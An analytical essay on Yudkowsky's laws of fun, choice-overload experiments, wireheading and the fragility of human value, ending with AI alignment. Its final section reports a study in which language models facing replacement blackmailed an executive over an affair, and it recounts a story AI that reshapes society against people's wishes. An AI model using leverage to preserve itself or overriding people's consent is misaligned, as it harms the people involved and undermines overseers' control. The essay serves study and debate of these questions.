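Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the most famous experiment in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. The large display attracted 60 per cent of passing shoppers and the small one 40 per cent. Of those who stopped, 3 per cent bought jam after seeing the large display and 30 per cent after seeing the small one. In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 6 were more satisfied with it than people who chose from 30.

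Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero, but the results varied widely. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants to find out when extra options do harm. They found overload more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the decision itself is difficult, when people don't know what they want, and when they intend to choose rather than just browse.

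The choice of a career or a partner fits that description better than the choice of a jam. But these experiments mostly concern small decisions that take minutes, so they can't show whether fewer options would make a life better over decades. The psychologist Barry Schwartz went much further and blamed an abundance of choice for stress and even clinical depression. Econlib (2004) countered by asking which choices he would remove to make people happier, and the experiments don't answer that question. Unlike a shopper who finds only six jams, people can't go elsewhere if the designer of their world removes an option.

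Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests. But when 23 laboratories tested the general idea in 2016, using a computer task instead of food, they found an effect close to zero.

Yudkowsky's most original argument is that a shortcut can spoil a game even for players who never use it. His example is a computer game in which a side corridor, always visible, bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal with all the rewards. Alicorn calls removing such a shortcut artificial difficulty. She plans to make butter one day, but she is glad she doesn't have to make it whenever she scrambles eggs. She also says she would resent an AI that could get her out of trouble but made her struggle instead, as she resented busywork at school.

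Players' experience is mixed on whether an available shortcut harms a challenge. One reader of *Harmful Options* always feels tempted to lower the difficulty of Skyrim after a hard fight. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* pointed to speedrunning, the sport of finishing a game as fast as possible. Software can help produce faster runs than any human could, yet people still regard the human contest as real. The Skyrim player can lower the difficulty and carry on, but a speedrunner who used the software would be in a different contest. A shortcut may therefore do less harm where people share a rule against it. If so, people could protect their own challenges by agreeing not to use the shortcut, without having to remove it from the world.

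### The Golden Oecumene

The most dangerous options in Yudkowsky's essays come from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In the novel's society, the Golden Oecumene, superintelligences called Sophotechs will supply any peaceful service a customer asks for, including changes to his own mind. Nobody may force a cure on an adult who has damaged himself. Helion warns his son Phaethon that a man can delete his judgment or free will in one rash moment.

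In *Devil's Offers* (2008), Yudkowsky objects to a future in which people must be strong at every moment. He came to believe that he had liked his old idea of a wish-granting AI because it was easy to sell to others. He would instead let people use dangerous powers they had developed themselves, but not hand them such powers. Anyone who wanted to edit their own brain would have to learn neuroscience and build the equipment. For the most dangerous acts, they would also have to do the original science, and a ruling superintelligence might be justified in banning textbooks in those fields. He hopes that anyone clever enough to develop such powers will also know better than to destroy themselves with them.

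James Miller replied that Yudkowsky had forgotten the novel's "Werewolf Contracts", which let a citizen appoint somebody who may use force to keep him away from addictions and harmful changes to his mind, so that one moment of weakness isn't fatal. Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract that lets the Church reconvert him if he ever loses his faith. If the law allows some of these contracts and forbids others, it relies on a view of which states of mind are bad, and somebody will ask why it doesn't forbid those states directly.

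Miller answered that he wanted protection only against temporary lapses. Over an endless life, he would almost certainly be much less rational at some point than he was today. He couldn't list every dangerous situation in advance, so it made sense to appoint a guardian to judge each one as it arose. This is a good answer for people who sign such a contract, but Phaethon and his father refuse to because it would make them feel like children. Yudkowsky thought many real people were at least that foolish and didn't deserve a horrific punishment for it. Miller largely conceded this, agreeing that many people alive today would do themselves great harm in such a world and saying he would want the Sophotechs to be somewhat paternalistic.

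A reader named Cameron identified a weakness in Yudkowsky's own remedy. If nobody may read how to use a dangerous power safely, people must learn by trial and error, and Cameron asked whether he could at least see the casualty statistics. Yudkowsky called this "a fair enough comment". He was used to AI research, where beginners fail without hurting anybody, and he conceded that someone editing their own brain might get no second try. Another commenter noted that learning how to make a change is easier than learning how to repair one. Requiring skill is therefore an unreliable way to restrict these powers, since people who know just enough to hurt themselves can still gain access.

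Other readers preferred delays, such as requiring people to stick to their choice for ten hours straight before taking any drastic step. A delay would stop most rash acts, but it wouldn't stop the confident person Yudkowsky had in mind, who tries a new brain for a while believing he can always change back.

Yudkowsky saw a second benefit in banning textbooks, as in the world he imagined without them. He thought everyone should experience a major discovery at least once, which is the idea behind law 20. Alicorn often just wants people to tell her things, and if somebody else already knows the answer, her own ignorance feels like a fake problem. A commenter called TheOtherDave compared the policy to leaving people ill so that they can appreciate health. Yudkowsky's example of the cancer cure shows that he would not withhold knowledge that relieves suffering. Even where little is at stake, a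 staged discovery may not be worth much. A reader of *Devil's Offers* observed that some people are content to solve puzzles, while others want to be right about something new.

### People who want something else

Alicorn objects that people differ too much for one list to bind everyone forever, though not all of her examples support this. Against law 6, she argued that evolution fitted people to survive on the savanna but not to thrive there, and that she would rather live in a park or a well-designed house. Robert Miles replied that Yudkowsky prefers the savanna only to a windowless office, because it engages the senses and the body. Miles is right about the wording, and a good house with a garden would satisfy the law.

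Alicorn's objection to law 8 is stronger. She sees no reason why a superb life must keep getting better. If it becomes tedious, it is no longer superb, and the problem is that it got worse. This is a sound point about value. But people tend to get used to good things, and some may need constant improvement just to keep feeling as good as they did. Law 8 is useful advice for them, but it gives no reason to disturb anyone who is content without improvement.

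Alicorn's response to law 9, on pleasant surprises, is one long scream. She later explained that she looks up plots on Wikipedia when the suspense gets too heavy. She doesn't mind coming across blueberries at a farmers' market, because she could have checked every stall, but she hates it when somebody withholds information. Yudkowsky had asked readers to compare a world where older people openly discuss the new abilities that come with age with one where they refuse to. He found the second more alive. Richard Kennaway chose the first because he thought life contains enough surprises without artificial ones. Publishing the answers and letting people who enjoy surprises look away would not satisfy both sides if Yudkowsky is right about the visible corridor, because an answer within easy reach would spoil those people's fun even if they never looked.

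One reader called Alicorn an anomaly. AdeleneDawner replied that people who are anomalous in some direction aren't rare, and a simple calculation with invented figures supports her. Suppose that each of the 31 laws suits 95 per cent of people, and that disliking one law doesn't make someone more or less likely to dislike another. Then only about 20 per cent of people (0.95 to the power 31) would be happy with all of them, so most people would object to at least one law even though each law is popular.

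Vladimir Nesov's defence, that the laws train readers to spot bad utopias, answers the fear that somebody will program them into an AI. He added that a programmer should give an AI a way of working out what the rules ought to be. Any such method will still produce some rules, and Yudkowsky accepts in *Devil's Offers* that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices. Alicorn's point about blame therefore still holds. Unless the designers deceive them, people who can't have what they want will know that somebody decided it. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for failing to offer them a trip into space, but the rules of a designed world, unlike gravity, are made by someone who could have chosen otherwise. Its designers can't escape blame by forbidding nothing, because they would then have to answer to people like Phaethon.

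Pavitra, another commenter, pointed out that if different people have different rules, somebody must still decide who gets which, and that letting people choose for themselves brings back the dangers in laws 17 and 18. Will Sawin suggested that the world could adapt its rules to individuals without asking them to choose. That might suit both Alicorn and the lovers of surprise, but a higher power would have to arrange each person's life, which Yudkowsky wrote law 13 to prevent.

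## Why not change people so that they enjoy anything?

Alicorn and the lovers of surprise could live happily under one set of rules if one side's tastes were altered to match the other's. Changing people's minds in this way would also cure boredom. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* presumed that a utopia exists to give its inhabitants the best possible feelings, which its designers could do by improving people's surroundings or by acting directly on the parts of the brain that produce emotion. The commenter asked why Yudkowsky discussed only the surroundings, and suspected that the reason was a moralistic belief that pleasure has to be "meaningful". Another reader joked that the saved and the damned could share one fiery pit in the afterlife if the saved had brains that enjoyed it.

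The serious version of this proposal would leave people able to love, work and explore as they do now. The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for replacing pain with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, which would give them reasons to act, but even their worst moments would be delightful. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* went further and saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, once nobody else needed rescuing from suffering.

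In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where machines do everything better than people, and people can use technology to adjust their own mental states, so nobody has to feel bored. Bostrom distinguishes between feeling bored and having a life that is in fact uninteresting. Peer, Egan's carver of table legs, is never bored while he carves, so Yudkowsky's horror at him must concern the life itself. A defender of Peer can reply that a life can only be interesting to someone, and that Peer is the one who has to live this life.

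*Against Against Boredom*, a post on LessWrong, gives one reason to keep boredom. In its toy moral theory, an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within its reach. Boredom drives the agent out of comfortable dead ends, so removing it would make the agent feel better but reduce its well-being. But the number of reachable states is a poor measure of a good life, since a new torture chamber also adds to it. A simpler point from the discussion is that people don't need to remove their capacity for boredom if they can fill the world with interesting things.

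### Surroundings before minds

Law 23 turns that preference into a rule that surroundings should be changed before minds, and that small mental changes should come before large ones. Yudkowsky explains his caution in *Changing Emotions* (2009), mainly through the example of a man who wants to spend a week as a woman. The man's brain has maps and reflexes for operating a male body, so even a martial artist would have to relearn his skills or have an AI rewrite them. If his emotions changed too, he might find his own memories alien, because different brain circuits formed them. Yudkowsky argues that to stay the same person, the man would need a new kind of brain that could work in both male and female ways.

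Several readers thought Yudkowsky had made this harder than it is. A transgender woman objected that he took gendered behaviour to be fixed in the brain at birth, when much of it may be social. Another commenter suggested that an ordinary brain might adapt to a new body and its hormones well enough to give most people what they meant by the wish. A third thought that people could decide to count the altered person as themselves. These replies weaken the example, but they don't make it safer to invent an emotion that no human has felt.

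Yudkowsky gives a more general warning about such mistakes: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." If a treatment makes someone content with anything, they will be content with the treatment too, so their approval is no evidence that it was good. Yet Yudkowsky doesn't want to keep our present emotions forever either, and doubts that anyone would want to keep craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. He says there must be criteria that separate good emotional changes from bad ones, and ends the essay by asking what they are.

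He had been more willing to change people in 2002, when he called some emotional adjustments "philosophically desirable" in *Singularity Fun Theory* and saw little point in "being too faithful to the human mode of existence". He considered connecting the pleasure of eating to a new sense, though he already rejected wireheading. He also worried about altruism in a world where nobody is in danger. One of his solutions was to adjust people so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as saving them from disaster.

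By 2009 Yudkowsky was mostly approaching the same problem by looking for other things to care about. In law 30 he suggests friends, truth and shared projects, and in law 31 he says novelists must not solve the problem by having a dark lord invade. Neither law requires people to feel differently about helping.

Law 24 does allow changes to feeling. Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. He would correct the imbalance so that touching a hot stove still raises a blister, but a two-second lapse of attention doesn't put someone in a wheelchair for life. Safer surroundings could prevent the accident, but strengthening pleasure or limiting pain would probably mean altering nervous systems. He leaves open whether real people should go further and abolish pain.

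So law 23 is a ranking and not a ban. A reader still found it strange, since changing minds seemed to be the whole purpose of the Singularity. Yudkowsky told a commenter named Dagon that such changes are "okay except when it isn't", which is honest but gives little guidance. He referred Dagon to *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), which explains the reasoning behind laws 21 and 22. It discusses a remark from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky agrees that any grander vision should be at least as much fun as that. But he objects to replacing human partners with artificial ones because it would remove some of the most complex fun available. Other minds are the most complicated things people deal with, and lovers also share each other's feelings.

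Yudkowsky recognises that human partners often frustrate each other, and in law 22 he proposes nudging what men are like and what women want until the two can fit. Alicorn said this flatly contradicted law 23. The two laws can coexist, because law 23 permits small mental changes as a second resort, but she was right that Yudkowsky had skipped the first resort. In three minutes she thought of several changes that might help before anyone altered a mind: perfect contraception and protection from disease, better health, more free time, complete privacy, better information about sex, and optional changes to the body.

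### From feelings to values

Pointing out the practical danger doesn't fully answer the commenter who wants to act on the brain directly, because a superintelligence might one day make the operation perfectly safe. The dispute would then be about what people value. If pleasure were the only terminal value, anyone who declined wireheading would be making a mistake.

Robert Nozick tested this idea in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to use it, including 84 per cent of those in a 2014 survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers. Attachment to the life they know explains part of this refusal. When Felipe De Brigard told participants in a 2010 study that they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. Attachment can't explain why the other half would leave, and people who cared only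 about pleasure would have no reason to. A hedonist can still argue that these people are wrong about what is good for them, but the machine wouldn't give them what they want.

Yudkowsky drew the larger conclusion in "Value is Fragile", posted on 29 January 2009, three days after the laws. He makes two claims there that are easy to confuse. The first, complexity of value, is that what humans care about has many independent parts and can't be reduced to one simple goal such as pleasure. The second, fragility of value, is that a future shaped by almost all human values, with one missing, could lose most of its worth.

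Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining the removal of one value at a time. A mind that has no desire for novelty but optimises everything else will find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings correspond to something real will feel that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. If the missing value is conscious experience, the mind may make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible.

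To illustrate the first case with invented numbers, suppose the best possible hour is worth 100 and the second best 99. A mind indifferent to repetition scores 200 by living the best hour twice and 199 by living each hour once, so it repeats the best hour. A person who gets a tenth less from a repeated hour scores 190 for repetition and 199 for variety, so that person chooses variety. A small difference in values therefore determines how all of time is spent, provided that one mind controls everything and pursues its highest score without compromise. A commenter who accepted that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would make a dull universe added this condition. If many minds compete, none can impose what is missing from its values on all the others.

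Complexity alone doesn't imply fragility. If thirty-one equally important goods add up, losing one removes about 3 per cent of the total, but if they multiply, losing one reduces the total to zero. A reader compared this to a tower, which suffers more from losing one of four large beams than one of twenty-five small ones. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one of these losses could be fatal, not that all of them would be. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list. The case for consciousness is the most persuasive, since without it nothing would matter to anybody. The case for novelty is weaker, because an endlessly repeated joy is still a joy to whoever feels it.

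The length of the list doesn't establish either thesis. Laws 3, 10, 11, 13 and 14 could all follow from one wish, that a person's own efforts should affect what happens. Laws 4, 5 and 20 are largely about learning. Law 31 is advice on plots, and part of law 17 is a psychological fact about how people react to losses. A critic might reduce the thirty-one laws to half a dozen values. Even half a dozen would contradict the theory that only pleasure matters, and one of them could still be indispensable, but Yudkowsky has to show that for each value separately.

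### An AI with 107 precautions

In his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", also from January 2009, a programmer who wants people to be happy creates an AI with 107 precautions but leaves something out. The precautions include never wanting to lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. The AI calculates that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless their minds change, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates ideal companions for both.

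Stephen Grass wakes up young again, with a lost fingertip restored, next to the most beautiful woman he has ever met. He won't see his wife or daughter for many years. One precaution shuts the AI down when 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death. This happens almost at once, but everything the AI has done remains in place.

This AI fully obeys the first half of law 23, since it changes everything except minds. The result badly violates law 21, on artificial partners. A small nudge of the kind law 22 recommends might have kept the families together, but the programmer had ruled it out. This example is a better defence of the two laws against Alicorn's criticism than anything in the list.

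The story is less convincing as evidence for fragility. Some readers thought the new world didn't sound so bad. Yudkowsky suspected they were being contrarian, and wondered how terrible he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But Stephen's world has no ageing and no lethal violence, and the AI promises his family long and happy lives. The AI is indifferent to promises and consent, which does great harm but doesn't make that world worthless. The story better supports complexity, because 107 precautions left out a value whose absence almost every reader notices within a page.

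### Would any intelligent mind get bored?

Human values would matter less if every capable mind came to share the important ones. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, argued that capable minds would all come to share boredom. An agent searching for better methods wastes effort if it keeps looking in the same place, so any efficient searcher will tend to move on. On this view, boredom is an instrumental value that appears without anyone programming it.

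Yudkowsky's counterexample is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts much of its effort into research on extracting resources and making clips. As discoveries become rarer, it does less research and more manufacturing, always by the best method it knows. It explores only because exploring leads to more clips. Humans may have acquired boredom for similar reasons, but they now want new experiences for their own sake, even when an old one would serve just as well.

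How long the AI continues its research depends on how much time it has left. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it makes 100 clips an hour, and that an hour of research has a one-in-ten chance of adding one clip to every later hour's output. An hour of research means making 100 fewer clips now, but it gains an average of a tenth of a clip for each hour remaining, so it is worthwhile if more than 1,000 hours remain. If the chance drops to one in a million, it is worthwhile only if more than 100 million hours remain, or about 11,000 years. An AI that expects to last for billions of years would therefore continue its research for a very long time, stopping when it reached the physical limit of efficiency and could improve no further.

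Tyler made nearly this point when he said that Yudkowsky's example describes a search that has run out of things to find. He also asked how a civilisation that mastered nanotechnology, fusion and space travel could be called dull. Its early history might well be fascinating, but a goal as narrow as paperclips has a best method, and once the AI finds it, only production remains. Another critic thought that competition would prevent this because rivals keep changing one another's circumstances and so have to keep learning, but that holds only as long as no competitor wins. Yudkowsky seems right that instrumental boredom can't be relied on to last, though Tyler is right that it could last much longer than the phrase "over and over" suggests.

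### How much do human preferences settle?

A commenter named Roko doubted that human values contain enough information to guide a far future. Roko argued that a brain stores a finite amount of preference, and that reading and experience add little to what people are born with. A whole group shares even fewer preferences. Satisfying those shared preferences would produce a "low grade utopia" resembling Banks's Culture, and anyone who tried to go further would fill the gaps with random influences from their environment.

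Roko tried to measure this by writing down a wish to understand all of science, solve the outstanding problems of philosophy and find the most compatible partner in the world. It took about 330 characters, which he counted as roughly 330 bits, enough to specify a small grid of black and white squares. Carl Shulman replied that the true figure was far larger, because the wish relied on information already built into English and human concepts. Roko accepted that concepts let a short wish cover more, but thought the person making it would then know less about what he would get.

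Vladimir Nesov answered by comparing a human mind to a slip of paper with a formula for pi on it. The paper can't calculate anything, but the formula determines the ten-thousandth digit. A human mind might likewise determine what would be good in a distant future without being able to picture it. Roko objected that the hundredth digit hardly changes the size of pi, so the later details of a good future might hardly matter. Nesov told him to think of the digits as playing out in time, each as important in its own moment as the earlier ones were in theirs.

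The analogy shows that a short description can have very long consequences, but not that human values work like a formula, which gives the same digits to everyone who uses it correctly. Roko pointed out that curiosity makes people sensitive to chance, as when someone sees a flock of birds and decides to find out what it is like to be a swarm. If so, the love of novelty that Yudkowsky wants to protect also makes the future harder to derive from present preferences. That isn't necessarily a problem, because people who value choosing their own lives may want a future that their present values leave partly open.

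### A narrow target

Philosophers have recently asked how exact the values guiding the future need to be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a future of abundance risks moral catastrophe, and that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, or if the ship has good navigation and is aiming for it. If the range of near-best futures is narrow, like a small island, a society that merely survives and grows rich will probably not reach one.

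*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses one reason to expect a small island, which is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. These might include how people treat digital minds, how they share resources in space, and what they believe a good life is. With ten factors and a score of 80 per cent on each, a future would achieve only about 11 per cent of the best possible value. This is a milder form of fragility, in which many moderate errors can do as much damage as one complete omission. The conclusion depends on multiplying the scores, however, and if they were averaged instead, the future would achieve 80 per cent of the best possible value.

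Roko's low-grade utopia would fail by this standard, although nearly everyone alive might be delighted to move there. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren or hollow. Our own world without any of its harm might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be wonderful for the people in it. "Value is Fragile" predicts a much bleaker future, one whose loss nobody would mourn. A narrow target for the very best outcomes is not evidence for that prediction.

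### Knowing what people value and acting on it

For AI, complexity of value implies that programmers can't write down everything an AI should care about. Heylighen (2026) agrees in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, giving the example of a shopper who weighs price, safety, beauty, reliability and much else, but can't say exactly how much each counts and is unaware of some of the criteria. But Heylighen argues that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, absorb human values implicitly from their training text. He believes they have no drives towards survival or domination, so the remaining challenge is to make them apply the values they have learned.

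His argument is theoretical, and experiments suggest that the remaining challenge is large. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra compared the values that language models stated with the actions they selected in situations covering twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The match was often poor and varied by model. A model that picks an action on a questionnaire is still only saying what it would do, so Aengus Lynch and colleagues went further in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study with the AI company Anthropic. They gave sixteen models control of email accounts in fictional companies. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it could use the affair to blackmail him. Some models did so in most trials, and several acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going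 ahead.

The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so we can learn little from the results about how often models behave like this in ordinary use. But the results do show that a model can recognise a value and act against it. Yudkowsky had earlier imagined an AI like this in "Failed Utopia #4-2". It tells Stephen that it can predict all his arguments and knows exactly how people would have wanted it to be programmed, but that it "was not programmed to care". A model's fluent description of human values is therefore weak evidence that all of those values guide its actions.
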